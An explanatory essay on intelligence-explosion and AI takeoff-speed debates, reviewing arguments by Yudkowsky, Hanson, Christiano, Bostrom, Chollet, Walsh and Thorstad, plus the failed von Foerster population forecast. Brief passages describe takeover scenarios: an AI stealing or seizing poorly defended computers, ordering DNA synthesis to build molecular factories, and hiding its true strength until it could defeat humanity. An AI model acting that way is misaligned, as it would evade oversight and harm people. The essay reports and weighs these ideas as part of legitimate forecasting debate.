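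Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Engineers might build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and a million such machines would achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually, which is roughly how he understands Hanson's position. In an intelligence explosion, *k* is well above 1 and each step is quick.

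Hanson asked why an AI project should pull ahead of the world when the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for building better tools, had not. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky answered that the difference was mainly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team members but didn't change their brains.

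Christiano objects that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, so the speed-up should build gradually. Yudkowsky replies that a reactor behaves very differently at a *k* of 1.001 than at 0.999. The blogger Scott Alexander finds the comparison confusing in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his account of a later debate between the two. Software improvements last, unlike neutrons, so an AI that can keep improving itself at all has already passed the threshold, however slow it is. AI can also help human researchers before it can replace them, so the human work needed for each discovery could shrink gradually towards zero.

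### From ape to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence that gains can outpace difficulty comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much work as the last, evolution should have slowed dramatically as our ancestors became more intelligent. The fossil record shows no such slowdown. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution is also inefficient, because it works through random changes without foresight. Yudkowsky reasons that if steady pressure from such a process produced steady gains, researchers who improve with each gain should produce accelerating ones.

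He finds more evidence in how much energy brains use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the body would do better to use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains would then shrink as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may respond to more efficient lamps by buying so much more light that they spend more on lighting than before. Better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

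Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were. They were also returns in survival and offspring, which may not correlate with the ability to do research.

The last step in this history seems to have been especially productive. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky attributes most of the second gain to better brain design, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when a larger one is useful. If AI has a similar step, developers could spend decades making limited tools and then, with one modest change, make a machine that can learn almost anything.

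Alexander uses a deliberately crude comparison to show how quickly this could happen. The steps between chimpanzees and humans took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when complex animals spread. The same fraction of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about one year.

Christiano replies that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology". A chimpanzee gains little from a slightly better grasp of engineering, so evolution could leave simple improvements unmade for millions of years. AI companies want to sell useful products, so they would adopt any simple change that made their systems much more useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps designing better products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had tried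 to sell anything before. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo calls Christiano's argument the "changing selection pressures argument" and is disappointed that such an influential argument has received so little engagement.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. A small change in design can therefore produce a very wide range of abilities at once, even without selection for them. He grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability from the start.

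Human evolution proves that a small biological change can have enormous effects. But a sudden jump in AI also requires developers to miss such a change until late, even though they are looking for it, and the history of apes can't show whether they would. Alexander concludes that the comparison deserves little weight. So far, language models have gained general ability unevenly over several generations and have been useful along the way. This fits Christiano's reply better than it fits a single step from limited tool to general mind.

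A later version of the argument compares evolution to the training of an AI system. Evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, and people then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. AI systems might likewise gain abilities far faster than training could add them. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that humans advanced so quickly for reasons specific to evolution. One possible reason is culture, which lets each generation keep what the last one learned.

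### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the argument to one formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a guide for an online reading group, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first, engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence.

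Ben Hoffman models how a system's ability grows after the crossover in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If a system has an ability of 1 at the crossover, does all its own improvement from then on, and initially gains one unit of ability a year, its later growth depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| Months after the crossover | Ability if recalcitrance rises in proportion to it | Ability if recalcitrance is constant | Ability if recalcitrance falls in proportion |
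|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value |

With constant recalcitrance, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If *I* is ability and *t* is time in years, d*I*/d*t* = *I*. Ability then grows exponentially, doubling every 8.3 months.

If recalcitrance falls as ability rises, a system that is twice as able does twice as much work and needs half as much work for each further gain. It therefore improves four times as fast, so d*I*/d*t* = *I*². If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and ability reaches infinity after a year. Korotayev's model gives the same equation for human population, but here it applies to a single machine.

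If recalcitrance rises as fast as ability, the machine puts more and more work into improving itself but gains only one unit of ability every year.

Bostrom illustrates falling recalcitrance with a team whose steady work doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Because the same effort produces ever larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling. If it keeps falling after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability becomes infinite after 18 months.

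Moore's law is the obvious example of such regular doubling, but Hoffman doubts that it supports the assumption. Chipmakers put increasing resources into research and manufacturing, so growing effort may explain the doublings even if recalcitrance didn't fall. Yudkowsky points out that the power of Intel's chips nevertheless grew faster than the cost of developing them. That suggests good returns on research but doesn't show that recalcitrance fell.

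Bostrom distinguishes three ranges for the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence:

| Bostrom's term | Duration |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

A sharp takeoff, as defined earlier, covers his fast range and the quickest part of his moderate one. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these would happen. The system in the example takes a year to reach infinity only because it starts by gaining one unit a year. If it started by gaining one unit a day, it would reach infinity in a day. Yudkowsky is just as uncertain about duration, and writes that the stage between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

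### Spare hardware and outside limits

The speed of the loop depends on which improvements an AI can make without waiting for the outside world. Yudkowsky expects it to choose the ones that yield gains soonest. If the AI keeps reinvesting the gains, an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that grows a hundredfold in a year. An AI would therefore improve its software and rent or steal existing computers long before it built a chip factory.

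He again appeals to evolution. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so a large gain in intelligence doesn't always require a huge increase in hardware. Extra hardware also makes each software improvement more valuable, because the better program runs on more machines. He thinks that adding computers alone might raise an AI's *k* from below 1 to above 1, but sees little way to estimate how likely this is.

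Bostrom called such unused resources an overhang. If the first human-level program needed little computing power, its owners could quickly run vast numbers of copies. If it could read much faster than people, it could also master everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up these resources on the way to human-level AI. A machine that reads with human understanding would presumably have learned to by reading most of the internet. The same person found Bostrom's overall case for a fast takeoff weak, because many projects attract more effort as they succeed but don't usually grow until they rival the rest of the world.

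This objection has held up well. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet in enormous data centres before the models could do much research. Yudkowsky had allowed that the first advanced AI might already be using vast amounts of hardware, but he argued that an AI that needs so much must have inefficient software and so has more to gain from better algorithms. That is reasonable, but the case for a quick start now rests mainly on software.

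IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* considers seven possible outside limits, which Sandberg had listed:

- the growth rate of the economy
- the availability of investment
- the time it takes to gather information through experiments
- the complexity of software
- the demand for hardware compared with the supply
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published the article in reply to Sandberg's question about which of these limits matter most. The article concludes that none is likely to be significant. Yudkowsky sees a general reason for optimism about getting around such limits, which is that an intelligent agent looks for a way past whatever slows it down, unlike uranium, which doesn't try to push out the rods that slow a reaction.

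He illustrates this with a scenario in which an AI learns to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. It can then make faster processors without conventional chip plants.

AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, has since become good at predicting protein structures, but no molecular factories have followed. Yudkowsky treated this ability as a gateway, yet it turned out not to require a general intelligence. The rest of his route remains speculative.

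### Why human trends might break

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improved at the rate they did because humans designed them, so faster designers should improve them faster. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience the time between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if such minds still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

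Chips might become harder to improve just quickly enough to cancel out the faster designers, but Yudkowsky considers this an unlikely coincidence. He argues that if difficulty rose that steeply, human engineers, whose brains don't get any faster, should already have seen their progress slow. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because Intel kept up the pace only by investing exponentially more researcher-hours and money in successive generations of chips.

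The economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters should model the behaviour that produces a pattern, because the pattern may not hold if that behaviour changes. For example, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve relied on this pattern and accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the pattern changed.

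The population-based forecasts have the same weakness. Kremer assumes that each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, and Korotayev's equations contain a constant, *c*, that plays the same role. This assumption was reasonable for the past because human brains hardly changed. Farming, printing and science made societies larger and richer, but nobody could use that wealth to buy a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could buy the equivalent. The constant would then rise, and a date calculated from its old value would be wrong.

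Hanson prefers to compare AI with earlier economic revolutions, because comparisons with similar events often give better forecasts than detailed reasoning about a new one. Yudkowsky agrees that people who want to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year, since one Christmas is much like another. But Kurzweil compares the singularity with Moore's law, Hanson compares it with the rise of farming and industry, and an online critic compares it with failed prophecies of a new world. Each comparison gives a different answer, and Yudkowsky knows no good way to choose among them.

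If past trends no longer apply, though, it isn't clear what anyone could calculate a date from. Yudkowsky accepts this and lists "when will an intelligence explosion occur?" among the questions we probably can't answer. He also thinks it's pointless to predict AI's arrival from Moore's law, because better software keeps changing how much computing power a given ability needs.

This makes his position hard to test, because it gives no date to check and he concedes that his model makes only vague predictions about speed. He still uses evolution, chess programs and chip design as evidence about how ability responds to effort, and objects only to extending their curves unchanged after the thinkers change.

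Under this objection, human trends also still hold until machines do much of the research. A forecaster could use those trends to estimate when that will happen, then expect growth to depart from them. Roodman's median date of 2047 would no longer be a good guide to when the explosion will occur. The explosion could come a decade earlier if machines took over research in the 2030s, or it might not have happened by 2047 if some necessary insight were still missing.

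Fermi understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave well enough to calculate in advance that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Nobody understands AI research that well, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect such precise calculations. Even a rough date for an intelligence explosion would require estimates of how much further progress each improvement in AI makes possible and how long each round of improvement takes.

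## The case for a gradual takeoff, or for none

Some critics of a sharp takeoff, such as Hanson and Christiano, think AI could make the world economy grow faster than it ever has, but they expect the growth to build up over years and across many companies. Others, including the AI researchers François Chollet and Toby Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad, doubt that there will be runaway growth at all. Evidence that many companies will share in the growth doesn't show that the growth will stay slow.

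### Many small insights

Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the tools in a set can all be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to repeatedly improve such a set, keeping the results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement among tools have happened before, but by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

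Douglas Engelbart came closer to UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would speed up its own improvement. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped them much. Most tools need a few big ideas and "thousands of small insights", and the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small project can't produce all of these itself, and if it shares its tools to get them, its competitors benefit too.

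Hanson also asked what lets one competitor get far ahead of the others. A large lead is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices and if each win makes the next one easier. The gap narrows if competitors buy inputs from one another, use the same standards and can see what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were shared among many more competitors. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information having become much easier to get from rivals.

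Yudkowsky accepted the list but added that competitors can't share everything. Any number of companies can copy a design, but an AI that took over the Internet's poorly defended computers could then keep rivals from using them.

So far the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies release freely downloadable models that are some months behind. But small leads could start to matter more. If one company's research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

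Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* names Christiano as the main defender of a gradual takeoff since Hanson.

### A weaker version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and the weaker one would already transform the economy. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that.

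Christiano turned the idea of a gradual takeoff into a testable prediction. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and that it will double in eight years before it doubles in two.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (about the present rate) | 2.8% | 2-fold |
| 8 years | 9% | 9-fold |
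| 4 years | 19% | 76-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 34-million-fold |

A takeoff that passes this test would still be extremely fast. Even the industrial economy, the fastest of Hanson's growth modes so far, takes about 15 years to double.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee much warning either. The hyperbola introduced earlier, which reaches infinity in year 32, doubles between years 24 and 28, and its first one-year doubling runs from year 30 to year 31. A government that waited for the four-year doubling to finish would have two years before the one-year doubling began. The test does distinguish smooth acceleration from a jump, because an economy that grew by about 3% a year and then suddenly doubled in a single year would fail it.

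*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects a gradual takeoff, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a smooth takeoff might well reach a given level of ability earlier than a sharp one, because more AI would be at work along the way.

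Christiano isn't certain that the takeoff will be gradual. He gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in a text chat. Both thought AI would eventually far exceed human ability. They predicted nearly the same things for the years before that, so they spent much of the conversation looking for a forecast they disagreed on.

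Christiano's argument depends on a slightly weaker AI being nearly as useful as a stronger one, which Yudkowsky thinks is often not the case. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than improving on one that flew slightly less well. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces some progress on a benchmark, reported in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although its rate of progress hasn't changed.

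OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is a similar example. Its score on a standard test of predicting text mostly continued an existing trend, but nobody had known which practical skills would appear at which score. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed. If Yudkowsky couldn't propose one, Christiano thought the objection was weak.

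Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where the decisive system would come from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was far stronger than its predecessors, and Christiano attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before. He expected AI as a whole to attract trillions of dollars, so somebody would already have made most of the worthwhile improvements. He also argued that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have started the explosion first. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could just as well be an odd prototype away from the main investment, like the Wright brothers' aircraft, which accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on ways to travel.

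Investors have since put large sums into AI. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That makes the crowded field Christiano described more realistic, though the field could still have overlooked a prototype.

Yudkowsky doubted that world output would grow smoothly even if the technology improved smoothly. Governments can take years to approve a self-driving car, and he has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy one. An AI that wanted to defeat humanity but couldn't yet do so would also have a reason to seem weaker than it was. Output could then grow at its usual rate until the world ended. This is a weakness of Christiano's test, because regulation or deception could make it fail even if he is right about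 the technology. World output has not yet doubled in four years, so the test is still open.

About three months later, the two men found something to bet on. Yudkowsky gave a slightly higher probability than Christiano did to an AI winning the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. AI systems have since achieved perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). But because the two probabilities were so close, the bet could not have provided much evidence about takeoffs.

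### Civilisation as a self-improving system

*The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay by Keras creator François Chollet, objects to the idea of a "brain in jar" that can grow more intelligent independently of its situation. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to control eight arms, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence. If ability depends this much on bodies, language and culture, these will soon limit what a better brain can do on its own. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

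He also argues that no intelligence is truly general. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. MIRI replies that the real world isn't a random sample of all possible problems, and illustrates this with predictions about a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of

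(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at about two-thirds. A person can also notice when heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern the rule cannot detect. In a world without patterns, no prediction method would do better than guessing. In our world, some methods work on far more problems than others, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than a person.

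The reply uses AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, to counter the point about culture. Human Go masters learn from a vast number of recorded games and from stronger players, but AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without knowledge that every human expert needs. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result isn't evidence that a machine could rediscover medicine alone.

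Chollet's more important claim is that civilisation already improves itself. Science produces computers and instruments, and scientists use them to do more science. He argues that if self-improvement led to explosive growth, this loop should already have produced it. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's conclusion that the process "progresses at a roughly linear pace" because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. Crivello likes the idea of civilisation as an extension of the brain, but he thinks civilisation's growth has already been exponential.

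Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, gave an earlier, quantitative version of the argument. The population of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. To explain this, he simulated a field with a fixed number of possible discoveries, for example 100, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers, all capable of the same amount of effort, take turns choosing the most valuable set of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

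He calls this decline exponential, but the three figures don't fit an exponential curve. If the third researcher's contribution had fallen by the same proportion as the second's, it would have been about 120.

Chollet then applies an exponential decline to an AI that studies AI and rewrites itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but adds less ability than the one before, by a constant factor. If the first discovery adds one unit of ability and each later one adds 20% less than the last, all of them together add only five units, however fast the AI works. Its ability must therefore level off, but the model doesn't fix the level. If each discovery adds only 1% less than the last, the total is 100 units. Chollet accepts that progress could look exponential at first if many big discoveries remain. His model therefore rules out endless growth, which hardly anyone expects, but allows a sharp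 takeoff that ends far above human ability.

The comparison with civilisation has another weakness. An AI company can copy a trained system, with everything it has learned, and speed up every copy with faster chips, whereas a university needs decades to train another physicist and can't make her think faster.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* is sceptical of an explosion but estimates how much this could add. It supposes that a company devotes twice as much computing power to AI research as ChatGPT needed to serve its 100 million users at the time. If the average user kept the system busy for a minute a day, that would be enough to run about 140,000 AI researchers at once. They would work around the clock and waste less time, so they might do the work of a million people. The essay assumes that about 10,000 people would have helped to build the first such AI, so the research workforce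 would grow about a hundredfold.

In Chollet's model, exponentially growing resources can keep progress linear, and resources that grow faster than that can speed it up. Human science depends on society to train more scientists, and Chollet expects that growth to end. AIs that do research could create some of the extra resources themselves, by making each copy cheaper to run or earning money for more computers. Extra copies would still compete for the computing power they need to test their ideas, which is the main reason the essay gives for doubting that a hundred times as many researchers would make a hundred times the progress.

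The essay's own argument against an explosion is that a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to sustain itself. A company that makes $10 million worth of products a year might spend $5 million on research that makes production 3% cheaper. It saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund a second round soon. Teachers also train other teachers, yet teaching hasn't improved explosively. These examples show that a feedback loop isn't enough to cause an explosion, but not how strong the loop would be in AI research, where the product is itself a researcher.

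### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes defenders' further claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. He considers the defenders' claim extraordinary, so he asks for strong evidence and examines what Chalmers and Bostrom offer for each premise.

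Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay as high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still designed no computers.

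Chalmers can avoid the second objection by talking only about design skill. But Thorstad points out that it is then no longer obvious that Turing was only slightly better than average at design, or that his machines could design anything. The first objection is harder to answer. A defender can say that returns only need to stay high until machines far surpass us, but we can't infer how long that would take from one example from the 1930s or 1940s.

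Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion requires recalcitrance, the effort each further gain takes, to stay low or fall. Thorstad examines five ways Bostrom suggests this could happen. Three are that engineers could simplify a computer copy of a brain, give an AI a whole library to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but too limited, and remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. The other two are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

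The reply about the library is too hasty. No one can read every book in the Library of Congress, let alone combine what they contain, so an AI that had absorbed them all would have something no person has. Thorstad is still right that this would be a single gain, which an AI couldn't repeat round after round.

Hoffman doubts that Moore's law shows falling recalcitrance. Thorstad supports him by noting that research on chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance rose. This correction is sound, and it removes the historical support for Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth.

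Growth can continue despite diminishing returns. A commenter on Harris's online summary of Thorstad's paper gave the strongest reply, which is that standard models of economic growth assume ideas get harder to find, yet still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and society can turn extra output into more AI workers. Kremer's population loop broke when richer parents had fewer children, but a richer AI company can buy more computers. A defender of the paper answered that it never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and that it is about machine intelligence, not the size of the economy. That is fair, but it means Thorstad has argued only that proponents of an intelligence explosion haven't proved their case, which is a weaker claim than that an explosion won't happen.

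Thorstad also doubts that AI could speed up every part of the loop. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Another commenter on Harris's summary replied that researchers can often substitute one input for another. When they run short of data, they can generate more with computing power or look for algorithms that need less. A tenfold speed-up would also still fit ten years of progress into one year.

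Thorstad's remaining evidence compares computing power with results. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, though whether linear gains count as slow depends on the units used to measure performance.

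### Exponential on which scale?

Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether growth in intelligence is "exponential" depends on the scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. Deep Rybka 3, rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, should therefore score about 18 times as many points as Deep Blue in a match between them. Because a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds, Thorstad's chess figures can't show by themselves that intelligence grows slowly.

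Walsh's point applies equally to claims that intelligence grows exponentially, but it doesn't rule out a sharp takeoff. The year in which a machine first outperforms every human researcher is the same on any scale that ranks them in the same order. The length of a takeoff is the time between two such events, so relabelling the scale doesn't change it. Switching to logarithms doesn't remove a finite-time singularity either, because the logarithm of 32/(32 − *t*) still grows without limit as *t* approaches 32. A scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of problems a machine can solve, would remove the infinity.

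Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point after which machine intelligence grows rapidly. Some people answer that we are the only animals able to design new intelligence. He replies that this assumes we are clever enough to start the process, which is the point in dispute. He expects limits on intelligence too. No computer can solve certain problems, and others become harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially faster machines barely help.

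He admits that there is no reason to think humans are at or near these limits. A commenter on Harris's summary goes further, arguing that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could build something smarter than themselves. It would then be a surprising coincidence if the limits were just above us. But we can't infer from this argument how far above us they are, or how hard they would be to approach.

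In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that it would improve itself explosively, and thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

### Old claims that 2026 has overtaken

Several of these papers support their case with descriptions of what AI could do at the time, and some of those descriptions are now out of date.

Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". By late 2026 that no longer described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that could do very different kinds of work, though its abilities were still uneven. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes when controlling a simulated humanoid robot. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI,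 November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on its designs bound to their targets.

Walsh wrote that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves" and that every improvement had come from human effort. That claim is now out of date, because AI helps build its successors. His more fundamental point was that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning in general. That point remains partly unsettled while people direct the research.

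*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, described AI as doing only routine coding and some preparation of training data. Its author expected generative AI to level off well short of superhuman general intelligence, and argued that text written by humans was unlikely to carry models past human ability.

AI systems have now proved or helped to prove major conjectures that mathematicians had not been able to settle. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. A month earlier, an OpenAI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. In *The Mathocalypse*,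 Scott Aaronson (October 2026) relays complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's view that the proof uses a completely new construction.

These results remove one reason for expecting machines to stop near the human level. They don't establish that AI research will accelerate itself, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new way of training AI requires expensive experiments. The essay's first test for an explosion, which compares how fast AI improves with how fast spending on it rises, also remains undecided. Under that test, progress that continues only because investment keeps growing exponentially is evidence against a takeoff.

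## Does history follow a curve that ends at a date?

World population left the curve predicted by von Foerster and colleagues decades before Friday, 13 November 2026, when their formula predicted it would become infinite. They used population estimates that ended in 1958, so data from every later year can be used to test the formula. The table compares its predictions with the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

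| 1 July | Formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) | Actual population compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% higher |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 12% higher |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 11% higher |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 4% higher |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 12% lower |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 38% lower |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 72% lower |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 98% lower |

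The joke date, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast fails even allowing for the formula's margin of error, which runs to the middle of 2032. If the population becomes infinite then instead, the formula still gives about 31 billion people for July 2026.

Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that on the 1960 curve, population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. At the actual 2026 growth rate of 0.83%, doubling would take 84 years. Even the number of people added each year has fallen, from 94 million in 1990 to 69 million in 2026.

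The growth rate fell behind the curve about twenty years before the population did. In 1963, when growth peaked, population grew by 2.28%, while the formula predicted only 1.56%. From 1974 growth was slower than the formula predicted, but by then there were 12% more people than predicted, and the population stayed above the curve until about 1993. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead that year, but it grew by 1.8%, while the formula predicted 2.5%.

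### How falling births broke the loop

The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had already reduced death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high. This temporary gap caused some of the rapid population growth of the 1950s and 1960s, and it helps explain why population was at first higher than the curve predicted.

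The demographic transition then broke one link in Kremer's feedback loop. More people may still produce more ideas, but better technology now mostly raises incomes instead of the number of surviving children, so the loop stops accelerating.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) defends the 1960 paper, arguing that von Foerster never believed the forecast. The 1960 paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady, and warns that it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. It mentions proposals such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Fertility has since fallen close to the paper's target of just above two, which Cohen attributes to people choosing to have fewer children.

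Rocha is right that the forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. But if a curve holds only until people change their behaviour, nobody can use it to date a singularity without also predicting when that change will happen.

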